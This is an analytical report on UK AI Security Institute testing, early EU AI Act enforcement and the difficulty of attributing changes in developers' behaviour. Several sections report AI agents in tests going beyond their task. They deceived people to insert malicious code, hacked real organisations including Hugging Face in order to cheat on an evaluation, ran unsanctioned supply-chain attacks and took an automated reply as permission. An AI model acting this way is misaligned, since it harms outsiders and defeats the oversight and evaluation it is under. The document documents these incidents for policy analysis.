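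These doubling times are easy to read too much into. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved almost all of them even under the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a figure. The fixed limit allows a fair comparison between old and new models, but understates what the new ones can do.

AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model may be scored as successful even if it reached the answer in a way the testers did not intend, so someone has to check its method as well as its result.

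The Zero Energy scores come from models with their cyber safeguards off, so they measure what the models can do, which is more than ordinary customers would get. The results still matter in practice, because AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and a thief who stole a model would not face all of them. But judging how dangerous the product on sale is requires evidence of both the model's ability and how hard its safeguards are to break. For the newest models, AISI has mostly published findings on ability.

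AISI has also tracked open models. In July 2026 it estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer estimate holds, safeguards on the closed models give defenders about half a year before open models reach the same ability.

### The incident during AISI's own testing

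On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking evaluation. AI agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. In its *Incident Report*, AISI said it had contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had by then been going on intermittently for three days.

AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. In ten of those runs an agent went beyond the task, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so these rates of misconduct are a rough guide at best.

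In the most serious case, an agent deceived real people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. Agents in later runs also picked up material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

The agents had internet access without breaking out of their secure environment, because AISI had deliberately given it to them so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests. It had accepted the risk of this setup with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as the models improved. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because this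 had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also implied that the agent could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. That might explain why an agent went outside that scope, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish when the agents were treating the situation as real and when they were treating it as fictional.

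Seven months earlier, AISI had seen no sign of models trying to copy themselves or hide their abilities unprompted. It now wrote that risks from autonomy and deception had appeared in the real world more clearly than ever before, without specific prompting. The finding was useful, but AISI had obtained it by accident and to the detriment of people who had not agreed to take part.

AISI promised to make testers justify internet access each time, monitor evaluations live so that it can block an action as it happens, and design tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. It would also check that its challenges can be solved by the intended route and look for similar behaviour in past tests. As well as helping to clean up what the agents had left behind, it said it would work with METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

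On 1 October, just after resuming most of its evaluations, AISI published an account of its security changes and the work that remained. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. AISI kept internet access switched off for the Zero Energy tests.

AISI also found a safer way to study this kind of misconduct. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which other AI models simulated the entire scenario, including the internet and the people on it, so the agent could take any action without touching a real system.

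AISI used the method on GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with the hacking filters off. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed one, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 29.2%. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks. It often requested permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The two older models never requested permission.

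The main limitation is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could bias the rate in either direction, since a model might be more cautious if it suspected a test or more reckless if it thought nobody could get hurt. AISI reviewed the transcripts and the earlier real incidents and concluded that the same behaviour was possible outside a simulation. The method also starts from misconduct that testers already know about, and AISI acknowledged that it had no good way yet to find new kinds.

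### What developers changed

AISI's findings can make a model safer only if the developer acts on them. AISI's reports to developers stay private, so the public evidence of fixes comes mainly from the people involved describing their own work.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards and decide how to release models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Computer Weekly that AISI works with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Neither statement identifies a model or a fix. The government also has an interest in presenting its institute as effective, and the companies benefit if the public believes someone has checked their products.

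AISI's comparison of two models, one that took ten minutes to break and one that took seven hours, is more informative because it rests on measurements. AISI linked the improvement to new layers of protection, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and to developers finding and removing universal jailbreaks more quickly. But it did not say whether one company made both models, so this is not a before-and-after test of a fix. AISI also broke the second model, so the comparison shows that an attack took longer but does not show that every vulnerability had been fixed.

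The next table sets out the changes for which there is some public evidence.

| Change | Who attests to it | What outsiders do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes to safeguards before release | Ministers and AISI, in general terms | Which models and flaws most of these statements refer to |
| Stronger protection against biological misuse | AISI, from its own attacks | How much of the improvement came from AISI's reports |
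| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Anthropic, which cited the model's hacking ability | Whether AISI's tests influenced the decision |
| Closer control of outside hacking tests | OpenAI | How strictly OpenAI applies it |

The best-documented change followed a failure in the testing. After AISI's incident and a separate one on 29 July at Irregular, a private testing company, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would review its procedures for outside evaluations. The review would focus on the riskier tests and cover requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run. OpenAI thanked AISI for its work on the incident and said it looked forward to continuing the collaboration.

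No developer or minister appears to have said publicly that AISI's findings delayed or stopped a release. The closest case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not make generally available, but the company attributed that decision to its own concerns about the model.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned attacks before its release, and OpenAI launched the model in early September despite a worrying result. AISI published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. For the tests, AISI had removed protections that OpenAI designed to block this behaviour, and customers get the model with them on, so the launch was not necessarily reckless. But AISI suggested that those protections might not be enough without secure environments and monitoring, and warned that both could become less reliable as models improve.

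OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, on 3 September. Six days later, after some customers had started using the model, OpenAI added a caution about its own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

### What the government did

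The government's most visible response to AISI's findings has been advice. After the Mythos Preview tests, it wrote to British businesses. AISI published its own recommendations with the results. Most were basic measures, such as installing security updates promptly, limiting who can access what, and keeping good logs. It also pointed companies to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme that helps organisations guard against common attacks. By May the NCSC had also published guidance for organisations on using AI models to find weaknesses in their own systems.

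This advice is not new, and companies would have been wise to follow it before Mythos existed. AISI's tests mainly gave them another reason to act quickly. The results also helped to show which companies are most at risk, because Mythos Preview succeeded against small and weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would get into a well-defended one.

The Zero Energy results in December, which included a perfect score, led to a stronger warning. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called them a significant step up and told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. He wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He also kept AISI's caveats, cautioning that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

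This link between a laboratory and an agency that businesses already listen to may be AISI's clearest contribution inside government. The NCSC had helped to review the network's security design, so it was well placed to explain the result to companies in its own post. According to the factsheet, AISI also works closely with defence science agencies, and its findings inform policy and talks with other countries. Little of that work is public, but some of the international work is, such as a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, with the American testing centre. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking.

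Advice to businesses does not solve the problem raised by AISI's July incident, because the agents that caused it were in a government laboratory. The reporting rules for serious AI incidents that ministers proposed in October, and the new unit to investigate rogue agents, would deal with events of this kind, though it is still unclear whether the reporting rules would apply to a laboratory like AISI's. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed incidents that summer, so ministers had several reasons to act.

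## What the EU rules have produced so far

By early December 2026, the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models had led to a year of private talks between the AI Office and developers, a collection of confidential documents, and formal questions to more than 30 companies, but no fines.

In their first year they could not have produced one, because the European Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

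### Duties without enforcement

The Commission planned to spend the first year helping providers comply. In its July 2025 announcement, carried by EUbusiness, it promised that the AI Office would work closely with them, especially those that signed the Code of Practice.

The European Commission's main tool was what it calls a technical compliance dialogue. Officials use these talks to judge whether a company complies, clarify the rules, and improve how the company assesses and reduces risks. The Commission also wrote that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it. But in its account, the Commission does not say how many talks took place, name any company or describe any practice that changed.

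Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives a similar picture. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. Because he deals with the AI Office on behalf of developers, he has some interest in stressing how much tougher supervision has become since.

Under the Code, signatories also had to give the AI Office a safety framework, and a Model Report for each new model with systemic risk. Outsiders can learn more from the frameworks than from the reports, because some companies publish their frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published similar documents before the Code existed, so a published framework alone does not show that the Code had any effect. Better evidence would be a company adding something to its framework that the Code requires and older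 documents often lacked, such as an estimate of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.

Anyone can compare a company's public framework with the Code's requirements, but the public version may be only a summary of the unredacted copy that the AI Office gets. An independent assessor who finds a gap therefore can't tell whether the company skipped the requirement or left that part out of the public version. Checking whether a company follows its framework is harder still, since most of the evidence is in the Model Report.

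The training-data summary is easier to check, because the Act requires companies to publish it. The cooperative year had mixed results at best on this requirement. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published only sketchy information about their training data, or none. Some had not answered the Commission's informal enquiries about copyright. A few may not yet have had to comply, since models released before August 2025 have until August 2027.

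Companies did report some serious incidents. In mid-July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the agents did this to cheat on their own evaluation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to a Commission official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before they became public.

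However, OpenAI did not submit the report the Act requires after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. The Commission later acknowledged this, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

The AI Office also used the year to prepare for enforcement. On 1 June the Commission announced its Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In July it announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on testing and evaluating models. According to the Commission, the AI Office had invited bids for outside technical help with AI safety, and one part of that contract covers evaluating AI agents.

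### The first formal requests

The table gives the main steps since enforcement began. Sources conflict on the date of the questions about the escaped agents.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 10 August | Rules on how it evaluates models and runs cases that may end in a fine enter into force |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
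| 1 September | The Commission confirms that it has written to more than 30 companies |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| October or 6 November | The AI Office asks OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission has both companies' replies, according to one report |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | Formal proceedings may open |

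The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* took effect on 10 August. For the first eight days that the Commission had the power to fine developers, it had no detailed procedure for doing so.

Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late because Euractiv reported on the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the later date.

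Some of the questions concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models, physically and online, from theft by humans or AI. It also asked how much access companies give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor models after public release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

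In its other questions, the Commission asked companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and to supply the missing summaries of their training data.

It is less clear how many companies received which questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq give that number for the copyright questions, while Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), based on a Commission briefing, gives it for the requests as a whole. Either way, the number of companies that had to answer about safety is not public. It is probably far fewer than 30, since few companies build models with systemic risk.

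Virkkunen said that not every provider received the safety questions, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them in recent months. This suggests that some companies had told the AI Office enough in those talks to avoid a formal letter. She did not name them.

She first named recipients on 9 October, when she told the German news agency dpa (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests. The requests to Chinese firms reach developers that AISI has no power to question.

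The AI Office titled its letters to model providers "Simple request for information", but dpa described them as binding, and the Act makes mishandling a request a ground for a fine. Mondaq explains that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems (finished products, as opposed to the models inside them), a company does not have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company ignores the first, and the company risks a fine only after that, so a developer that ignored the August letter would probably have received a reminder first.

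The questions about outside evaluators may point to a broader reading of the law. In November Virkkunen told journalists that the Act itself obliges companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them. The Code includes that commitment, but the Act does not explicitly require it. She may have been speaking loosely, but if the Commission reads Article 55 that way, Meta and other companies that refused to sign the Code would have to bring in outside testers too.

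### Questions about the escaped agents

The Commission took a harder tone in September. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German site Heise, quoted a Commission spokesman as saying it was high time providers put their house in order and got their most advanced models under control. Soon afterwards, the Commission followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic in particular.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the EU asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, and which incidents had happened in Europe or affected organisations there. The EU also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since.

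Reports conflict on when the AI Office sent these questions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, wrote on 17 October that it had already sent formal requests to both companies, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Her article relied on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also gives October, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quotes Virkkunen as saying in Lisbon that the specific questions went out "last Friday", 6 November.

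Virkkunen's statement is the best evidence for a November request because she was speaking on the record about her own department, but it does not rule out an earlier one. The October reports may describe the August requests, which she had just confirmed went to both companies, or the AI Office may have asked about the incidents twice. KultureGeek counts two requests to each company, which would fit one in August and one in November, but its source for the count is unclear.

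Explaining the new questions, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. The office had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report incidents works only if the company notices them, and the developers' monitoring evidently missed some.

The problem went beyond these two companies. On 18 September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, Soares reported. Virkkunen also mentioned incidents elsewhere, but she named only OpenAI and Anthropic as receiving the follow-up questions. It is unclear why she did not mention Google.

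In early December, a European Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. These requests are a preliminary step that the Commission may use to prepare an investigation. Some October headlines gave the impression that a formal case had already begun, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which announced an investigation.

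Bloomberg's sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. Any fine would almost certainly come later in 2027 at the earliest, after the companies had answered the Commission's preliminary findings. KultureGeek noted on 4 December that the Commission had not penalised either company.

The RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents, and those that Anthropic disclosed in July, all happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. The companies' duties already applied, but they could argue that the Commission cannot punish them for what they did before that date. A failure that continued afterwards, such as a report still missing or a risk assessment never corrected, would be a safer basis for a case.

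President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reported that the investigations could also raise tensions. The Commission still fined Google a total of €890 million in July under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the conduct of large online platforms, according to etailment.

### Whether the Act reaches a model still in testing

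The agents escaped during tests, and the AI Act mainly covers products on the market. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore have to settle whether the Act's safety duties apply to a model that its developer is still testing.

The Commission told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's large pre-training run (the main stage of training) until its retirement. Virkkunen took the same position on 9 October in a Reuters interview, which Cointelegraph relayed in *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*. She also rejected the criticism that the EU's rules are out of date.

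The Act's deadline for notifying the Commission of a model can fall months before the model's release, which suggests that the Act is meant to address unreleased models. The Code's commitments on development and incident reporting also suggest this.

Constantin reported that lawyers who disagree rely on the Act's exemption for models used only for research before release. On this view, the Act does not yet regulate a model in a test environment, so a developer that let its model hack a company during a test may have broken other laws but not the Act.

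Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market". The Commission's strongest powers are also designed for products on the market, since a recall has little effect on a model that isn't sold in the EU.

The Commission could try to avoid the question, for example by arguing that the exemption does not cover a model that was already on sale. Stan identified one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack as Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. If Sol was on the EU market by mid-July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the Act did not yet cover the model, though it could still say that the test itself was research.

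A narrower argument would be that the Act leaves contained research alone, but that this research was not contained, because a developer is no longer using an agent only for research once the agent breaks into someone else's systems. The Commission would then have a case about the escapes without gaining control over every laboratory experiment. But the developer's legal position would depend on whether the agent got out, which is an awkward way to regulate precautions that a company has to take beforehand.

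Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then have to show that the company had not properly assessed the risk that its agents would get out, but not that hacking Hugging Face was itself a breach. Most of the evidence would be in the company's own documents, which may be why the AI Office has spent months asking for them.

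The outcome matters because testing is one of the most dangerous stages in a model's lifecycle, when testers often remove its safeguards and instruct it to hack systems. If the lawyers are right, the Act's safety duties don't cover testing, the stage at which these incidents happened. The Commission's reading would let the AI Office question a developer about a model the developer has never offered to anyone in Europe, and companies could fairly say that this goes beyond a law about products.

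Having signed the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic are in a weaker position than a company that has not, and they can hardly claim that it ignores testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators should check whether the two are keeping their commitments, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. The Commission would still have to tie any fine to the Act itself.

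Pandit also doubted that restricting a model after an incident would do much good, because the company can say that it has fixed the problem or that it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He would prefer regulators to state in advance what they could demand, such as cutting off a company's models from the internet until it has solved its safety problems. AISI kept internet access off for some of its own tests after its agents misbehaved in July, so the idea is practical enough.

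Gori raised a related difficulty with the EU's Product Liability Directive, which sets out when a manufacturer must pay for damage. A manufacturer can defend itself under the directive by arguing that it lost control of a product against its will. An AI developer could argue this about an escaped agent, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough or whether to consider what the developer had done to prevent the escape.

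Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in September that she would bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. A Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had everything in place to enforce safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agreed that the legal powers exist, but told Soares that the AI Office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

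### Why outsiders see so little

Much of the AI Office's work is not public. The compliance dialogues are private, and Model Reports are confidential apart from any published summaries. Members of the Scientific Panel sign a declaration of confidentiality before they start work, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. That page includes the topics discussed at the panel's special meeting, such as loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves, but not the panel's conclusions.

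The EU rules may have had effects that outsiders cannot see. If officials had asked a company in early 2026 why it trusted its test environment, and the company had tightened its controls in response, neither side would have had to tell anyone. If those controls then stopped an agent from escaping, nobody would know that an incident had been avoided. The effects of AISI's private reports to developers are hard to see for the same reason, but AISI also publishes tests of named models, which outsiders can examine.

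The lack of proof that the dialogues failed does not show that they worked. The Commission is the main source for the claim that they improved anything, and it has an interest in saying so. The incidents of summer 2026 came after almost a year of talks, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies in contact with the AI Office. The talks may still have dealt with other risks or prevented worse incidents, but they did not produce containment good enough to hold these agents.

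Missing training-data summaries are evidence that the cooperative approach has not yet worked, and outsiders can see when one is missing because companies must publish them. The unreported RubyGems incident is also evidence, because the Commission itself confirmed it.

The AI Office may also have produced little because it has few staff. Stan reported in July 2026 that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people, under a third of the office's staff. This unit would examine a frontier model if the Commission ordered a developer to hand one over. AISI has a much larger technical staff for that kind of work.

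The Commission can cover part of the shortage with outside experts from its panel and from contractors, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has access to some American models. But in September the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment. It was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this but would not say which models it hoped to test.

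In the autumn, the small staff had to read replies from dozens of companies while following a series of incidents and preparing a possible case against two of the world's richest AI developers. The first safety questions went out on 24 August, and Virkkunen said on 9 November that the AI Office was still analysing the answers. That is not slow for a regulator that expects a company to challenge its decisions in court, but the developers moved faster, with OpenAI and Anthropic both releasing new flagship models in the meantime.

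Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and wants stricter regulation, called the information requests "a necessary first step" but not enough to enforce the Act. The requests nevertheless went further than a year of dialogue had. The Commission had put formal questions to developers in the US, Europe and Asia, and at least OpenAI and Anthropic had answered them.

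## Why the shared companies prevent clean attribution

British ministers say that the AI Security Institute (AISI) helps developers fix their models, and the European Commission says that its talks with developers improve how they manage risk. Either claim could be true, but to check it an outsider would have to show that a particular rule or programme caused a change. Such attribution is very hard, mainly because the most important developers deal with the UK and the EU at the same time. Publishing AISI's reports and the AI Office's files would help but would not remove the problem.

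### Effects and counterfactuals

A programme's effect on a company is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done at the same time without the programme. Researchers can't observe the second, called the counterfactual, so they estimate it from something they can observe, such as the company's own past behaviour or that of a similar company.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the US government, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. These scores don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because a company that had always tested its models would score well on testing without having changed anything. The researchers therefore wanted future commitments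 to include reports that clarify whether companies changed "relative to what they may have done absent making such commitments".

For any practice that someone can count, such as the share of new models that outside experts test for help with biological weapons, the parts add up like this:

*practice = trend + UK effect + EU effect + interaction*

- trend: what the company would be doing now if neither regime existed, given every other pressure on it
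- UK effect: what AISI's testing would add on its own
- EU effect: what the AI Act and the Code of Practice would add on their own
- interaction: anything extra, or anything lost, because the company faces both at once.

A company can be in one of four situations.

| | AI Act does not apply | AI Act applies |
|---|---|---|
| No AISI testing | trend | trend + EU effect |
| AISI testing | trend + UK effect | trend + UK effect + EU effect + interaction |

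OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are now all in the bottom-right cell, so their records give only the total of four unknown parts. Researchers could work out each part by subtraction if they had comparable companies in all four cells. For example, subtracting the top-left cell from the bottom-left one would give the UK effect. Adding a fifth company from the bottom-right cell would make the total more precise but would not separate the effects, which statisticians would call not identifiable.

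Even well-designed trials can have trouble separating the effects of measures introduced together. *Prevention Science and Health Equity* describes the Communities That Care study, which randomly assigned some American communities to receive help setting up family, school and community programmes for young people. The trial could assess the package's overall effect on drug use and delinquency, but not the precise effect of each programme. AI developers also received a package of measures, but without random assignment.

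### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that four large developers released 20 models in 2023 and another 20 in 2026. Outside experts tested eight of the 2023 models and 16 of the 2026 models for biological misuse, so the share tested rose from 40% to 80%. By 2026 all four developers worked with AISI and had duties under the AI Act.

If there is no interaction, the trend, the UK and the EU must together account for the 40 points. Here are three ways they could do so.

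| Explanation | Trend | UK effect | EU effect | 2026 share without AISI | 2026 share without the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies were heading there anyway | +30 | +5 | +5 | 75% | 75% |
| AISI made most of the difference | +10 | +25 | +5 | 55% | 75% |
| The AI Act made most of the difference | 0 | +10 | +30 | 70% | 50% |

All three fit the data equally well, since each starts at 40% and ends at 80%. They differ on what would have happened otherwise, which is what a government needs to know. A Treasury official judging whether AISI is worth its budget would care a lot whether the share without it would have been 75% or 55%, and the two observed figures can't show which.

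The trend could also be negative. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of AI governance, argues that competition wears down voluntary commitments, because when one lab weakens its safety standards the others have a commercial reason to follow. Suppose that competition alone would have cut the share from 40% to 20%. The two governments would then deserve credit for 60 points, although the visible rise was only 40. If the share had stayed at 40%, they would still deserve credit for 20 points, although they would appear to have achieved nothing.

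A more detailed series may not help, since epidemiologists had the same difficulty with much better data. In 2020 researchers at Imperial College London tried to estimate how much five measures, from self-isolation to full lockdown, had slowed COVID-19 in 11 European countries. As *The coronavirus response* recounts, they reported a large effect for lockdown. They also wrote that governments had introduced the measures so close together that the "individual effects of other interventions are not identifiable".

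Other researchers then questioned how the model had reached its result. According to *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, the measures changed so often before lockdown that the data could not determine the effect of each one. The Imperial team dealt with this by assuming that a few large changes were more likely than several small ones. A different method gave an apparently contradictory estimate of when infections began to fall.

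People sometimes credit a change in an AI company's behaviour to the most prominent event around that time, such as the start of the AI Act's duties or a famous AISI test. They may be right, but two regimes and a handful of companies provide too little data to tell if they are wrong.

The example also assumes that someone knows the true shares, but Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public. They acknowledged that a company might keep a commitment without publishing evidence. The Code makes signatories document outside tests, and some of those tests may then appear in published summaries. The public figures could therefore rise because companies started reporting tests they were already running.

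"Outside testing" can also mean very different things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 10% for having third parties repeat its tests of safeguards. The company's framework used external experts only to supplement its own staff and included no detail on the methods or the expertise required. In a yes-or-no count, that would look the same as several weeks of work by AISI.

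### The period when only AISI was testing

AISI was testing unreleased models for about eighteen months before the EU's duties began in August 2025. During that time the companies appear to have been in the bottom-left cell, with AISI but without the AI Act. There are several problems with treating the difference between their practice then and their practice in 2026 as the EU effect.

Attribution is difficult partly because companies knew the EU rules were coming. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a year before the duties applied, and a company that takes months to train a model and build a testing team has good reason to start early. Christoph describes the AI Office's first year as a collaborative phase in which it worked with developers and others on the Code. So some of what companies did in early 2025 may have been preparation for the EU rules.

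Continuing the invented example, suppose the share had reached 60% by July 2025 and 80% a year later. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the EU's effect is at most 20 points. But if half of the earlier 20-point rise was preparation for the AI Act, the EU's effect is up to 30 points, and the simple comparison wrongly attributes ten of them to AISI or the trend.

Anticipation could also bias the result in the opposite direction. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a company had a reason to release a model in July 2025 rather than September. It might also have put off a new testing programme until it saw the final Code. Either choice would make practice before August look worse, and the comparison would then make the EU rules look more effective than they were. It is hard to know how often either happened, because companies have little reason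 to announce it.

Companies also respond to a regulator's actions, which may not coincide with the date a law takes effect. Christoph gives the example of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality adjusted once they saw the Commission using its powers. If AI developers do the same, the effect of the EU rules has no single starting date.

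The developers also influenced the rules, since they were among the contributors to the Code. Some of its commitments presumably describe what the more careful companies were already doing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. What counts as best practice depends on what developers and evaluators already do. If a company's conduct matched the Code in autumn 2025, the company may have been following the Code, or the Code may have been based on what the company already did.

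AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and then OpenAI's o1. If one of those tests led a developer to fix something, nobody could sensibly divide the credit between the two institutes.

Some of the practices are also older than AISI. Wang and colleagues record that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made their commitments to the White House in July 2023, four months before the British government set up AISI. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming covering biological and chemical threats. So the bottom-left cell contains American pledges as well as British tests, and a researcher would need good records from before July 2023 to separate the two.

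Another set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from a 2024 summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted. Charnock and colleagues note that these also include outside evaluations. Whether the commitments count as part of the UK effect depends on whether the term means AISI's tests or British diplomacy in general. Anyone who claims a UK effect should say which they mean, because a case for expanding AISI's laboratories is different from a case for holding more summits.

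Changes in company behaviour after the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 are hard to attribute to those powers, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their agents' hacking shortly before. The date still seems a cleaner cut-off than August 2025, since it was publicly known and companies could not choose it. According to The Indian Express, Commission officials who spoke to reporters on 31 July used the incidents to stress the importance of developers monitoring their models. A company that tightened its monitoring that August could have been responding to the new powers, the public scandal or both.

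### Companies outside one regime

If comparing a company with its own past does not work, researchers usually look for a company that the policy did not affect. *Evaluating the Health Impact of Large-Scale Public Policy Changes* reviews how public health researchers do this when they cannot run a randomised trial. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in places where a policy applied with the change in places where it did not. If the share of tested models rose by 40 points among companies under EU rules and by 25 points among companies outside them, the estimated EU effect would be 15 points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rules.

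When no single place is a good match, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of several unaffected places that resembled the affected one before the policy began. Either method needs a comparison group that the policy did not affect.

The AI Act binds Meta even though Meta refused to sign the Code, and refusing is likely to bring more questions from the Commission. Comparing Meta with Anthropic would therefore estimate the effect of signing the Code instead of complying in another way, but not the effect of EU law. If the extra questions led Meta to test more, the gap between the two companies would shrink, and a careless reader might conclude that the EU rules had no effect.

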